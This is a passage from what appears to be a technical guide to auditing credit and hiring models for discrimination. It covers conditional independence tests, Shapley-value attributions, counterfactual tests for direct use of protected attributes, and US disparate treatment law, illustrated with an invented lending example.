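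An auditor who conditions on income therefore has to assume something about how other variables depend on it. Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, assume that the distribution of the feature and outcome changes smoothly with the conditioning variable, which justifies dividing that variable into bins. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) also takes this approach. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) instead assumes a monotone relationship, such as debt tending to rise with income. The auditor can also use knowledge of how the feature depends on the conditioning variables, perhaps learned from a much larger data set without outcomes.

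Shah and Peters suggest a test whose assumptions are easier to judge, the generalised covariance measure. For debt and default given income, it has three steps:

1. Predict debt from income, and predict default from income, with any regression method.
2. Subtract each prediction from the true value.
3. Test whether the two sets of errors are correlated.

The test is valid if the product of the mean squared errors of its two regressions, which estimate the average debt and the default rate at each income, shrinks faster than one divided by the number of records. Many standard methods achieve this when the averages change smoothly with income. The test can still miss a dependence that changes direction, as the dependence on job change does between groups, because opposite correlations can cancel out when averaged.

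In practice, poor regressions cause many of the false alarms. He et al. study a widely used family of tests based on kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two records are. If the errors of both regressions still depend on income, they correlate with each other, and the test finds a dependence that isn't there. Choosing the kernel to increase power also tended to produce more false alarms. An auditor can check for false alarms by creating artificial features from only income and random noise, then counting how often the test flags them.

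### Weak points of particular estimators

The nearest-neighbour estimate of T had no general theory of its sampling error until 2026. The ordinary bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing records, generally fails for the version without a conditioning set. Gao, Han and Li (2026), in *Limit theorems of Azadkia-Chatterjee's conditional graph correlation*, prove that the estimate, corrected for bias where necessary, is approximately normal in large samples, and provide a fast way to estimate its variance. Their work builds on nearest-neighbour results that assume continuous variables, so the theory may not cover an audit with yes-or-no outcomes and a few racial groups.

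The estimate's low power has been hard to fix. Shi and colleagues ran their tests with the exact distribution of the outcome given the conditioning variables, which auditors almost never have, and the tests still had low power. Replacing the ranks with exact values from that distribution would not have helped either.

*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Asemota and Hooker, 2025) assesses the fairness of the process that produced the data, rather than of a particular model. To estimate demographic parity, it fits one flexible model of the outcome and another of group membership, both using the other features. It then corrects the estimate for errors in the outcome model and calculates a confidence interval. The estimate is doubly robust, so it stays close to the truth if either model is right.

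The intervals are more fragile than the estimate. In 1,000 simulated data sets per setting, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value this often:

| Models of outcome and group | 500 training records | 10,000 training records |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities supplied | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Both of the correct form | 91.7% | 95.0% |
| Outcome model wrong, group model of the correct form | 87.3% | 94.7% |
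| Both wrong | 67.9% | 72.0% |

More data fixed the first kind of shortfall but not the last. When both models were wrong, the estimate was off by about 1.6 percentage points at both sample sizes.

Asemota and Hooker also estimate the conditional mutual information between outcome and group given the features. When the true value is zero, the usual formula for the estimate's variance also gives zero, so the normal approximation fails, as it does for the t-test of an irrelevant feature. In two simulation designs with a true value of zero, intervals from their simpler estimator contained zero 3% of the time in the first and never in the second. Its estimates fell below zero, although conditional mutual information cannot be negative. An improved estimator, which adjusts the fitted probabilities until the correction is negligible, raised these rates to 97% and 100%. Its test for dependence still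 falsely detected dependence 9% of the time in one design and never in the other.

The paper's first version applied the simpler estimator to the Adult data, obtained a value just below zero, and concluded that income and sex are conditionally independent given the other columns. The simulations weaken that conclusion, because an estimator that comes out too low tends to miss real dependence. When a test rarely rejects independence, a failure to reject doesn't show that the variables are independent.

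### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose the lender could buy a second flag, based on surnames, that is as common as the neighbourhood flag in each group but unrelated to it within groups. A model using only the surname flag would be exactly as accurate as one using only the neighbourhood flag. The neighbourhood flag's permutation importance would be zero in the first model and 0.0072 in the second, and the models' accuracy would give no reason to prefer either figure.

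*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2019), by Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici, proposes reporting the lowest and highest importance that a feature has in any model of a chosen type whose error is close to the best. They couldn't inspect the workings of COMPAS, the proprietary score behind the reoffending data, so they applied the method to models that imitated it. Among the models that did this nearly as well as the best one, some didn't use race and sex and others used them moderately, but all relied more on age and criminal history. The data could therefore limit how much COMPAS might depend on race and sex, but couldn't show whether it depended on them at all.

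The range of a feature's importance across near-best models can change with the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), by Jon Donnelly, Srikar Katta and colleagues, therefore draws many bootstrap samples, finds the near-best models for each, and reports the distribution of that importance across all of them.

Ghosh and colleagues provide partial evidence that this matters for protected attributes. Most of their 14 classifiers were about equally accurate, yet sex ranked above the other features in some and last in others. This is partly because several of the classifiers in which sex ranked lowest never received it when making predictions. The three classifiers with the least reliable accuracy were among those in which sex ranked highest.

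Within-group importance is zero in every model for a pure proxy that is also unrelated to the model's other inputs within each group, as König and colleagues' first theorem implies. A genuine predictor scores zero in models that ignore it, but at least one good model gives it a nonzero score. An auditor who suspects a proxy should therefore look at the largest score across many good models. For a deployed scorecard, the score in that model still measures what the column contributes today, and the range of scores across good models shows how that contribution might change when the lender retrains the scorecard.

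### Checklist

- Find out whether the group labels are self-reported or inferred, and measure their error rates on a sample with known groups.
- Flip some labels at random and note which features gain importance.
- Don't judge a neighbourhood or surname column with labels inferred from addresses or surnames.
- Report the number of people in every group, with a confidence interval for each within-group gap.
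- Set the smallest gap that matters before looking at the data, and call a feature a pure proxy only if the interval excludes anything larger.
- Repeat the analysis with the original categories after merging any groups.
- When conditioning on a continuous variable, state the assumption behind the test and try the test on artificial features that should pass.
- Retrain the model on different samples and with different random seeds, and report the lowest and highest within-group score among models of similar accuracy.

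## What attributions can show about disparate treatment

A disparate treatment claim concerns why a lender or employer treated someone differently, but an attribution only divides a prediction, or a model's performance, among the input features. An auditor therefore has to know which facts are legally relevant before deciding what an attribution can add to the evidence.

### The legal standard

The plainest form of disparate treatment is a decision that openly takes a protected attribute into account. It counts as disparate treatment even if the decision-maker has no hostility towards the group and relies on an accurate generalisation about it. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a city department made women pay more than men into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court accepted that the generalisation was true but held that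 the practice violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination.

Neutral criteria are harder to assess. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old man shortly before his pension rights were due to vest. Those rights depended on years of service, which tend to rise with age. The Court held that a decision based on years of service is not necessarily based on age. It left open the possibility that an employer would be liable if it targeted people close to a pension because it assumed they were older. Two employers could therefore use the same years-of-service column, equally correlated with age, and only the one that used it as a proxy for age would break the law.

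Knowing that a rule has unequal effects is also different from intending those effects. *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) was a constitutional challenge to a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men. The Court required proof that the legislature chose the preference at least partly because of its effect on women, and not merely in spite of it.

The current credit rules also depend on intention. The CFPB's 2026 rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B and changed the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special purpose credit programmes. It took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Under the new official comment on proxies, reproduced by the National Consumer Law Center, ECOA covers neutral criteria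 only if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

The end of disparate impact under Regulation B doesn't permit lenders to use proxies for protected attributes. Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a legal blog, warns creditors that neutral criteria adopted as proxies still count as intentional disparate treatment. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact claims in employment and housing but has never decided whether ECOA allows them. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

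Civil rights and community groups filed the second lawsuit against the rule in October, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Federal enforcement has also narrowed, as the FTC stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

Employment law differs because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an agency cannot remove it by regulation. In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close charges based on disparate impact alone. Workers can still sue over disparate impact. In a disparate treatment case under Title VII, a worker can establish a violation by showing that race or sex was a motivating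 factor, even if the employer also had other reasons.

An audit can therefore come close to proving open use of a protected attribute, but it can prove only part of a proxy claim. The neighbourhood flag predicts nothing within groups, which undermines a lender's argument that it distinguishes safer from riskier applicants of the same race. But a lender that never held data on race would have seen a 12-point gap in default rates and might have chosen the flag in good faith. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as emails, design documents, the reasons staff gave for adding the column, and what the lender did after learning how it worked.

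### One applicant, two models

A model uses a protected attribute directly if changing that attribute alone changes the prediction. It uses a proxy if the protected attribute affects predictions only through other columns. Some models do both. The invented data can supply a pure case of each:

| Model | Group A, other neighbourhoods | Group A, flagged | Group B, other neighbourhoods | Group B, flagged |
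|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-only model | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Group-only model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both models give an average score of 0.30. A group B applicant from a flagged neighbourhood scores 0.06 above average in the flag-only model and 0.10 above average in the group-only model. The two Shapley values below divide the excess in each model between group and flag.

The Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over every order of revelation, comes from game theory, where it shares out a team's winnings. With v(T) for the expected score once the features in T are known, the value for group is

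½ [v(group) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(group and flag) − v(flag)].

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020) explain in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that this is the only division that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, the shares of two models combine in the same way as the models do, a feature that never changes v gets nothing, and features that always change v equally get equal shares.

These conditions don't determine v, and there are two common ways to compute it. The interventional version keeps the revealed features and fills in the others from a randomly chosen applicant, which removes any correlation between the revealed features and the rest. Someone in group B then has a 50% chance of receiving the flag, the rate in the whole population. The conditional version fills in the others only from applicants who share the revealed features, so someone in group B has an 80% chance.

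| | Flag-only, interventional | Flag-only, conditional | Group-only, interventional | Group-only, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(nothing) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| v(group) | 0.30 | 0.336 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| v(flag) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| v(group and flag) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Shapley value of group** | 0 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| **Shapley value of flag** | 0.06 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.03 |

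The interventional version credits only the column each model uses. It correctly shows that the flag-only model doesn't respond to group, but an auditor who relied on it alone would miss the proxy.

The conditional version gives group a positive value in both models, so an auditor can't conclude from a positive value that the model uses group directly. When two columns match perfectly, the conditional version can't distinguish the two models at all. Suppose everyone in group B had the flag and nobody in group A did. A model that scored people at 0.40 or 0.20 by group would then produce the same scores as one that did so by flag. The conditional version would give each column 0.05 in both models, while the interventional version would give 0.10 to whichever column the model used.

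The conditional version also does not separate a pure proxy from a useful predictor. Low income predicts default within groups and the flag does not, yet group's conditional value is higher in the model that uses only low income. In that model, a low earner in group B scores 0.392, and group's conditional value is half of 0.055, or about 0.028, compared with 0.018 in the flag-only model.

Frye and colleagues found a similar contrast in census data, using a neural network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Marital status mattered more than family relationship on the interventional version, but the two were equal on the conditional version because they are closely correlated. Frye and colleagues prefer the conditional version, since the interventional one can evaluate a model on people who have never married but are recorded as husbands. That is a good reason when the aim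 is to describe real people, but an auditor trying to detect direct use sometimes has to separate columns that normally go together.

### Changing the order of revelation

Frye and colleagues drop the requirement that equally informative features get equal shares. Their asymmetric Shapley values give more weight to some orders of revealing the features than to others, or use only some orders. An analyst who knows that one feature causes another can reveal the cause first. Race and sex precede education, occupation and address, so they would be revealed first.

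If the analyst reveals group first, group's attribution in the flag-only model is 0.336 − 0.30 = 0.036, and the flag's is 0.024. In the group-only model, group's attribution is 0.10 and the flag's is zero. The proxy is more visible than in the ordinary conditional version, where group received 0.018 in the flag-only model.

The 0.036 is the amount by which group B's average score exceeds the overall average, and every member of group B receives it. Its use in a disparate treatment case is limited because it measures a difference in average scores between groups. The same calculation gives group a larger figure, 0.055, in the model that uses only low income, a column with some legitimate predictive value.

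The flag's remaining 0.024 is not its legitimate share either, because an attribution of a prediction describes what moves the score, whether or not the movement is justified. For a flagged applicant in group A, the group-first values are −0.036 for group and +0.096 for the flag. The model adds those 9.6 points even though flagged and unflagged members of group A default equally often.

In the census experiment, Frye and colleagues revealed age, sex, native country and race before the other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. The model was 85% accurate, and always predicting the lower income would have been 76% accurate. Sex gained importance because it helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which the model also relied on.

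To detect discrimination, Frye and colleagues reverse the order, revealing the accepted grounds for a decision first and the protected attribute afterwards. The protected attribute then gets credit only for what those grounds leave unexplained. They tested this on two simulated college admissions datasets. In the fair one, the college admitted 62% of men and 38% of women only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the unfair one, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record, and the rates were 64% and 36%. In both datasets, ordinary Shapley values were nonzero for every feature. When department was revealed first, gender's value was zero in the fair data and clearly above zero in the unfair data.

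The result depends on the list of accepted grounds. If the flag is on the list, revealing it first makes group's attribution 0 in the flag-only model and 0.04 in the group-only model, so the test detects direct use of group but allows the proxy. If only income is on the list, the test can detect the proxy. In the model that uses income and the flag, group's attribution for a flagged low earner in group B is about 0.7 points when group is revealed between income and the flag. It is zero when group is revealed after both, because they determine the score. The average over the three permitted orders is about 0.25 points. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal assumptions would cancel the method's benefits, and ask users to have a domain expert check the assumptions.

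### Cohort Shapley and COMPAS

Auditors often have a file of past predictions but no access to the model that made them. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, apply a conditional Shapley value that needs only such a file. To explain one person's prediction, the method starts with the average prediction for everyone. As that person's features are revealed, it narrows the data to people who match on them and records how the average changes.

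*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) compares eight attribution methods. Only cohort Shapley and the learned conditional version that Frye and colleagues use can credit a variable that the model did not receive, and only cohort Shapley can do so without the model. However, exact computation time grows exponentially with the number of features.

Mase and colleagues studied 5,278 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, whose risk of reoffending within two years had been predicted by COMPAS. They used five features: race, sex, age in three bands, previous convictions in five bands, and whether the charge was a felony. Race was not an input to COMPAS itself. They counted defendants as predicted to reoffend if COMPAS placed them in the fifth risk decile or above.

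Race nevertheless had a positive value for every Black defendant and a negative value for every white defendant. The table shows the average value of race for each group. The false positive and false negative rows show errors as a share of all defendants.

| Quantity explained | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reoffend | +0.067 | −0.101 |
| Recorded as reoffending | +0.032 | −0.048 |
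| Record minus prediction | −0.035 | +0.054 |
| False positive | +0.022 | −0.033 |
| False negative | −0.014 | +0.021 |

In the first row, learning a defendant's race raised the expected rate of high-risk predictions by an average of 6.7 percentage points for Black defendants and lowered it by 10.1 points for white defendants. COMPAS did not receive race, so race was associated with its predictions through other variables. These figures don't identify those variables or show whether they had a legitimate purpose, and they cannot be evidence of direct use.

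The second row shows that race had about half as much effect on recorded reoffending as on the predictions, so the predictions overstated the difference between the groups. Part of the overstatement may come from turning risk deciles into yes-or-no predictions. In the flag-only model, group's conditional value for the flagged group B applicant is 0.018 for the score and 0.07 for actual default, so the scores understate the difference. If the lender predicted default for everyone scoring above 0.30, group's value for that yes-or-no prediction would be 0.15, and the same model would seem to overstate the difference. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with the original scores and other cutoffs.

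The opposite problem occurs with sex. Being a woman lowered the expected rate of recorded reoffending by 8.5 percentage points but lowered COMPAS's predictions by only 0.2 points. COMPAS therefore overpredicted recorded reoffending among women, which shows that treating people alike in predictions can leave large errors for one group.

Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. They note that adding a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of the effects, and that experts would have to decide which defendants and variables belong in the comparison.

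### Testing for direct use

If an auditor can query the model, changing only the protected attribute and comparing the predictions is a more direct test than any attribution. This change moves all 1,000 scores by 0.20 in the group-only model and leaves every score the same in the flag-only model.

The test resembles the one for but-for causation in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a Title VII case in which the Supreme Court described changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. But a court looks at the whole decision, and the auditor may have tested only one model within it. A lender whose scoring model has no race column will always pass, even though an earlier step might use race to choose which model scores the applicant, or a loan officer might override the result. The auditor should run the test on the whole process where possible, changing any column that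 the software calculates from the protected attribute along with the attribute itself.

The auditor should also alter the protected attribute in many real records and report the share of decisions that change, the largest change in score and its direction. A model can raise scores for some members of a group and lower them for others, so an average change of zero doesn't rule out direct use of the attribute. Some altered records will be odd, such as a woman recorded as a husband, and the auditor should check whether they account for the result.

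A similar test can measure reliance on suspected proxies. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that scores each job applicant twice, once as recorded and once with listed proxies neutralised. The auditor flags the decision if the outcome changes, so each flag comes with a concrete example of the proxies' effect. Auditing n decisions takes 2n queries. The method misses proxies that nobody listed. It would also flag decisions that depend on low income if someone listed it as a proxy, so the audit doesn't settle the legal question of whether income belongs on the list.

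### Testing logged decisions

If the auditor cannot query the model, past decisions can still show whether people of different groups with the same relevant features received different results. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, developed such a test for rankings of people, for example by credit risk or suitability for a job. It has four steps:

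1. Measure how similar each pair of people is in relevant features, in protected attributes and in rank.
2. Remove the part of the similarity in rank and in protected attributes that the relevant features explain.
3. Measure the association that remains, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Generate artificial protected attributes from the relevant features alone, repeat the calculation 1,000 times, and count how often the artificial score is at least as high as the real one.

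Ferrara and colleagues combine a test that accounts for the relevant features with one that ignores them. If neither test shows an association, they conclude that the protected attribute has no influence. They call the influence indirect if the association disappears once they account for the relevant features, and direct if it remains.

In simulations with 1,000 people, Ferrara and colleagues' method detected direct influence and rarely reported it where there was none. They also replaced the protected attribute with random noise in the Adult and COMPAS data and ranked people by a formula they controlled. Their method correctly found no dependence, while two of the three competing methods reported some. On five real data sets, they found no influence for most protected attributes but a direct influence of race in Adult. They used recorded income as the ranking in Adult, so this result shows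 that race remained associated with income after they accounted for the other columns. It is not evidence that an algorithm used race.

"Direct" influence in this test also differs from direct use of a protected attribute. Suppose the lender's log contains the flag-only model's scores. If the auditor counts the flag as a relevant feature, flagged applicants in both groups score 0.36 and the test finds no direct influence. If the log contains income but not the flag, and neighbourhood is unrelated to income within groups, then the average score at every income level is 0.264 for group A and 0.336 for group B. The test would report direct influence, although the model never received group as an input. Ferrara and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the ranking could use only the listed features and the protected attributes, but an outside auditor can rarely be sure of that.

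They also class it as causally impossible for groups to have the same results overall but different results once the auditor accounts for relevant features. A lender can produce this pattern, however. Suppose each group has 500 applicants, and 100 in group A and 400 in group B have low incomes. The lender approves everyone without a low income, none of group A's low earners, and three-quarters of group B's. It therefore approves 400 people in each group, but the rates match only because it treats low earners differently by group, which is direct use of group membership. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that two influences never cancel out. An auditor who finds this pattern should investigate it rather than dismiss it as an error.

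### Where the weight goes after removal

Lenders commonly respond to a finding of direct use by deleting the protected attribute and training the model again. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show how this can shift its influence to correlated columns. In their example, loan officers set interest rates using an applicant's salary x₁ and race z:

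rate = base − x₁ − z.

The data also include x₂, a score for the wealth of the applicant's postcode, which the officers ignored. Suppose all the variables are on the same scale, race has a correlation of r with postcode, and salary is unrelated to either. A regression that includes race recovers the officers' formula and gives postcode no weight. Without race, the regression becomes

rate = base − x₁ − r x₂.

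Postcode now affects the rate only because it helps to reconstruct race, and its weight grows with the correlation.

The same thing happens in the invented data. A model with both group and the flag gives the flag no weight and separates the groups by 20 points. The correlation between group and the flag is 0.6, so deleting group gives the flag a weight of 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. The gap between the groups' average scores falls only from 20 points to 7.2, even though group's interventional Shapley value for the flagged group B applicant falls from 0.10 to 0. Deleting group also raises the scores of 100 flagged members of group A from 0.20 to 0.36.

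Grabowicz and colleagues confirmed the shift in simulations that gradually raised the correlation between one feature and the protected attribute. They propose essentially the same averaging that Pope and Sydnor recommended for proxies. The averaging preserved the weights of the other features, and the resulting model passes a test of direct use.

They compared it with several fairness methods on COMPAS, German credit data and Adult, after removing 500 Black defendants without recidivism from COMPAS to strengthen its racial bias. Most of the other methods produced smaller gaps between groups in the rate of favourable predictions. But those methods either used the protected attribute directly or changed the weight of at least one closely correlated feature, and they were significantly less accurate. In one simulation, methods with a fairness constraint gave growing weight to a feature that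 had no effect on the outcome, because it was correlated with the protected attribute.

Averaging doesn't remove the effects of past discrimination from a feature such as salary. Grabowicz and colleagues would correct salary first and then the loan model. This correction requires knowing how much of the pay difference is unfair.

They call the transfer of weight "induced discrimination", but that is a statistical definition. A lender that deletes race to comply with the law, and doesn't realise that postcode has taken its place, has not obviously designed a proxy with the intent the CFPB's comment requires. The lender's position is weaker once it learns of the shift from an audit. Under *Feeney*, knowledge alone would still not amount to intent, but deciding to keep the column because it reconstructs race would.

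### Formal limits

Even an exact Shapley value can give the wrong answer about a particular applicant. Suppose a model uses group and job change, which half of each group have, and produces these scores:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Job change | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| No job change | 0.40 | 0.10 |

An applicant in group B who changed jobs scores 0.40, but would score 0.30 in group A. The Shapley value for group is still zero, because revealing group first lowers the expected score from 0.30 to 0.25, revealing it after job change raises the expected score from 0.35 to 0.40, and the two effects cancel. The interventional and conditional versions agree because group and job change are unrelated. An auditor relying on either version would tell the applicant that group made no difference.

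Group can also receive attribution when changing a person's group would not change their score. In a model that correctly predicts default from group and job change, a job changer scores 0.30 in either group. Group still receives an attribution of 0.05 for a job changer in group B, because revealing group alone raises the expected score to 0.40.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues, covers methods such as Shapley values, whose attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline and combine linearly across models. It proves that, for flexible enough models, these methods can do no better than random guessing at tasks such as predicting how a model responds to a small change in a feature. Once the task is well defined, running the model repeatedly can work better.

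The theorem describes what can happen, but attributions are more reliable for simple scorecards, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. In these models, if two people belong to different groups, the difference between their interventional values for group equals the change in score from switching group. In the group-only model, the values are +0.10 and −0.10, and switching changes the score by 0.20. But auditors who can compute these values can usually switch group and measure the change directly. *The Attribution Impossibility*, discussed earlier, identifies a separate limit on attributions when features are correlated.

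Averages across a population can hide differences between subgroups. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, trained four models to predict whether patients would continue medication for opioid addiction. Race and age were influential, but their effects on predictions varied substantially between subgroups. The models also overestimated the likelihood that Black patients would stop treatment early.

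### Coding, manipulation and human judgement

Ordinary choices about how to record a feature, such as grouping ages into bands or encoding race differently, can change its attribution without changing any of a lender's predictions. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), by Hyunseung Hwang, Andrew Bell and colleagues, shows this for SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values.

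Attributions can understate the effect of group membership when a model stores it in more than one column. Suppose the group-only model has one column for membership of A and another for membership of B, and it subtracts 0.10 for A and adds 0.10 for B. The scores are unchanged, but the interventional version now gives each column 0.05 for someone in group B. An auditor who ranks the columns separately will see only half the true effect in each. Adding the two values restores the 0.10.

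Duplicating a proxy can shrink group's conditional attribution. If the data contain ten identical copies of the neighbourhood flag, group comes before all of them in only one of every 11 orders. Its value in the flag-only model falls from 0.018 to 0.036 / 11, or about 0.003. To prevent this, the auditor should treat all columns for one characteristic as a single feature and decide how to code them before looking at the results. Developers can also manipulate explanations to conceal a model's reliance on protected attributes.

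Even when an explanation is faithful, its reader has to understand it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), by Navita Goyal, Connor Baumler and colleagues, compared models that used a protected feature with models that used a proxy. Explanations helped participants notice direct bias but not proxy bias, and made them more likely to agree with the model's biased predictions in both cases. Telling participants how the proxy correlated with the protected feature helped them recognise unfairness and make fairer decisions.

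Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl reached a compatible result in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), where participants predicted people's occupations from short biographies. Explanations that highlighted words in the biographies did not help participants tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Participants overrode more of the recommendations that matched gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were irrelevant to the job and clearly linked to gender, but they followed recommendations that reinforced stereotypes when the words seemed relevant to the job.

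A neighbourhood flag or an income column looks relevant to lending, so reviewers are unlikely to recognise a proxy from a chart of Shapley values. An audit report should list each feature's attribution alongside its relationship with the protected attribute and its predictive value within groups.

### What each finding supports

| Finding | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
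| Changing the protected attribute alone changes the score | Direct use, the strongest statistical evidence of disparate treatment | Hostility, or the absence of a legal exception |
| Changing it never alters a score | No direct use by this model on the tested records | The absence of proxies, or of direct use elsewhere in the process |
| Nonzero interventional Shapley value for the protected attribute | The model responds to the attribute for at least some inputs | A different score for this applicant in another group |
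| Zero interventional value for one applicant | Little by itself | The absence of direct use |
| Nonzero conditional or cohort Shapley value | The attribute carries information about predictions | Direct use, or an illegitimate proxy |
| Large value with the protected attribute revealed first | A difference in average scores between groups | Different treatment of similar applicants |
| Nonzero value with accepted grounds revealed first | An association that those grounds do not explain | Intention |
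| Logged decisions differ between groups after accounting for relevant features | Direct use or an omitted feature | Which of the two is responsible |
| A feature predicts nothing within groups | No statistical reason to use it among people of the same group | A deliberate choice of proxy |
| A correlated feature gains weight after removal of the protected attribute | Some of the attribute's predictive value has moved to that feature | An intention to move it |
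| Internal records show that staff chose a feature to stand in for race | Intention, the element that attributions cannot supply | The size of the effect on applicants |
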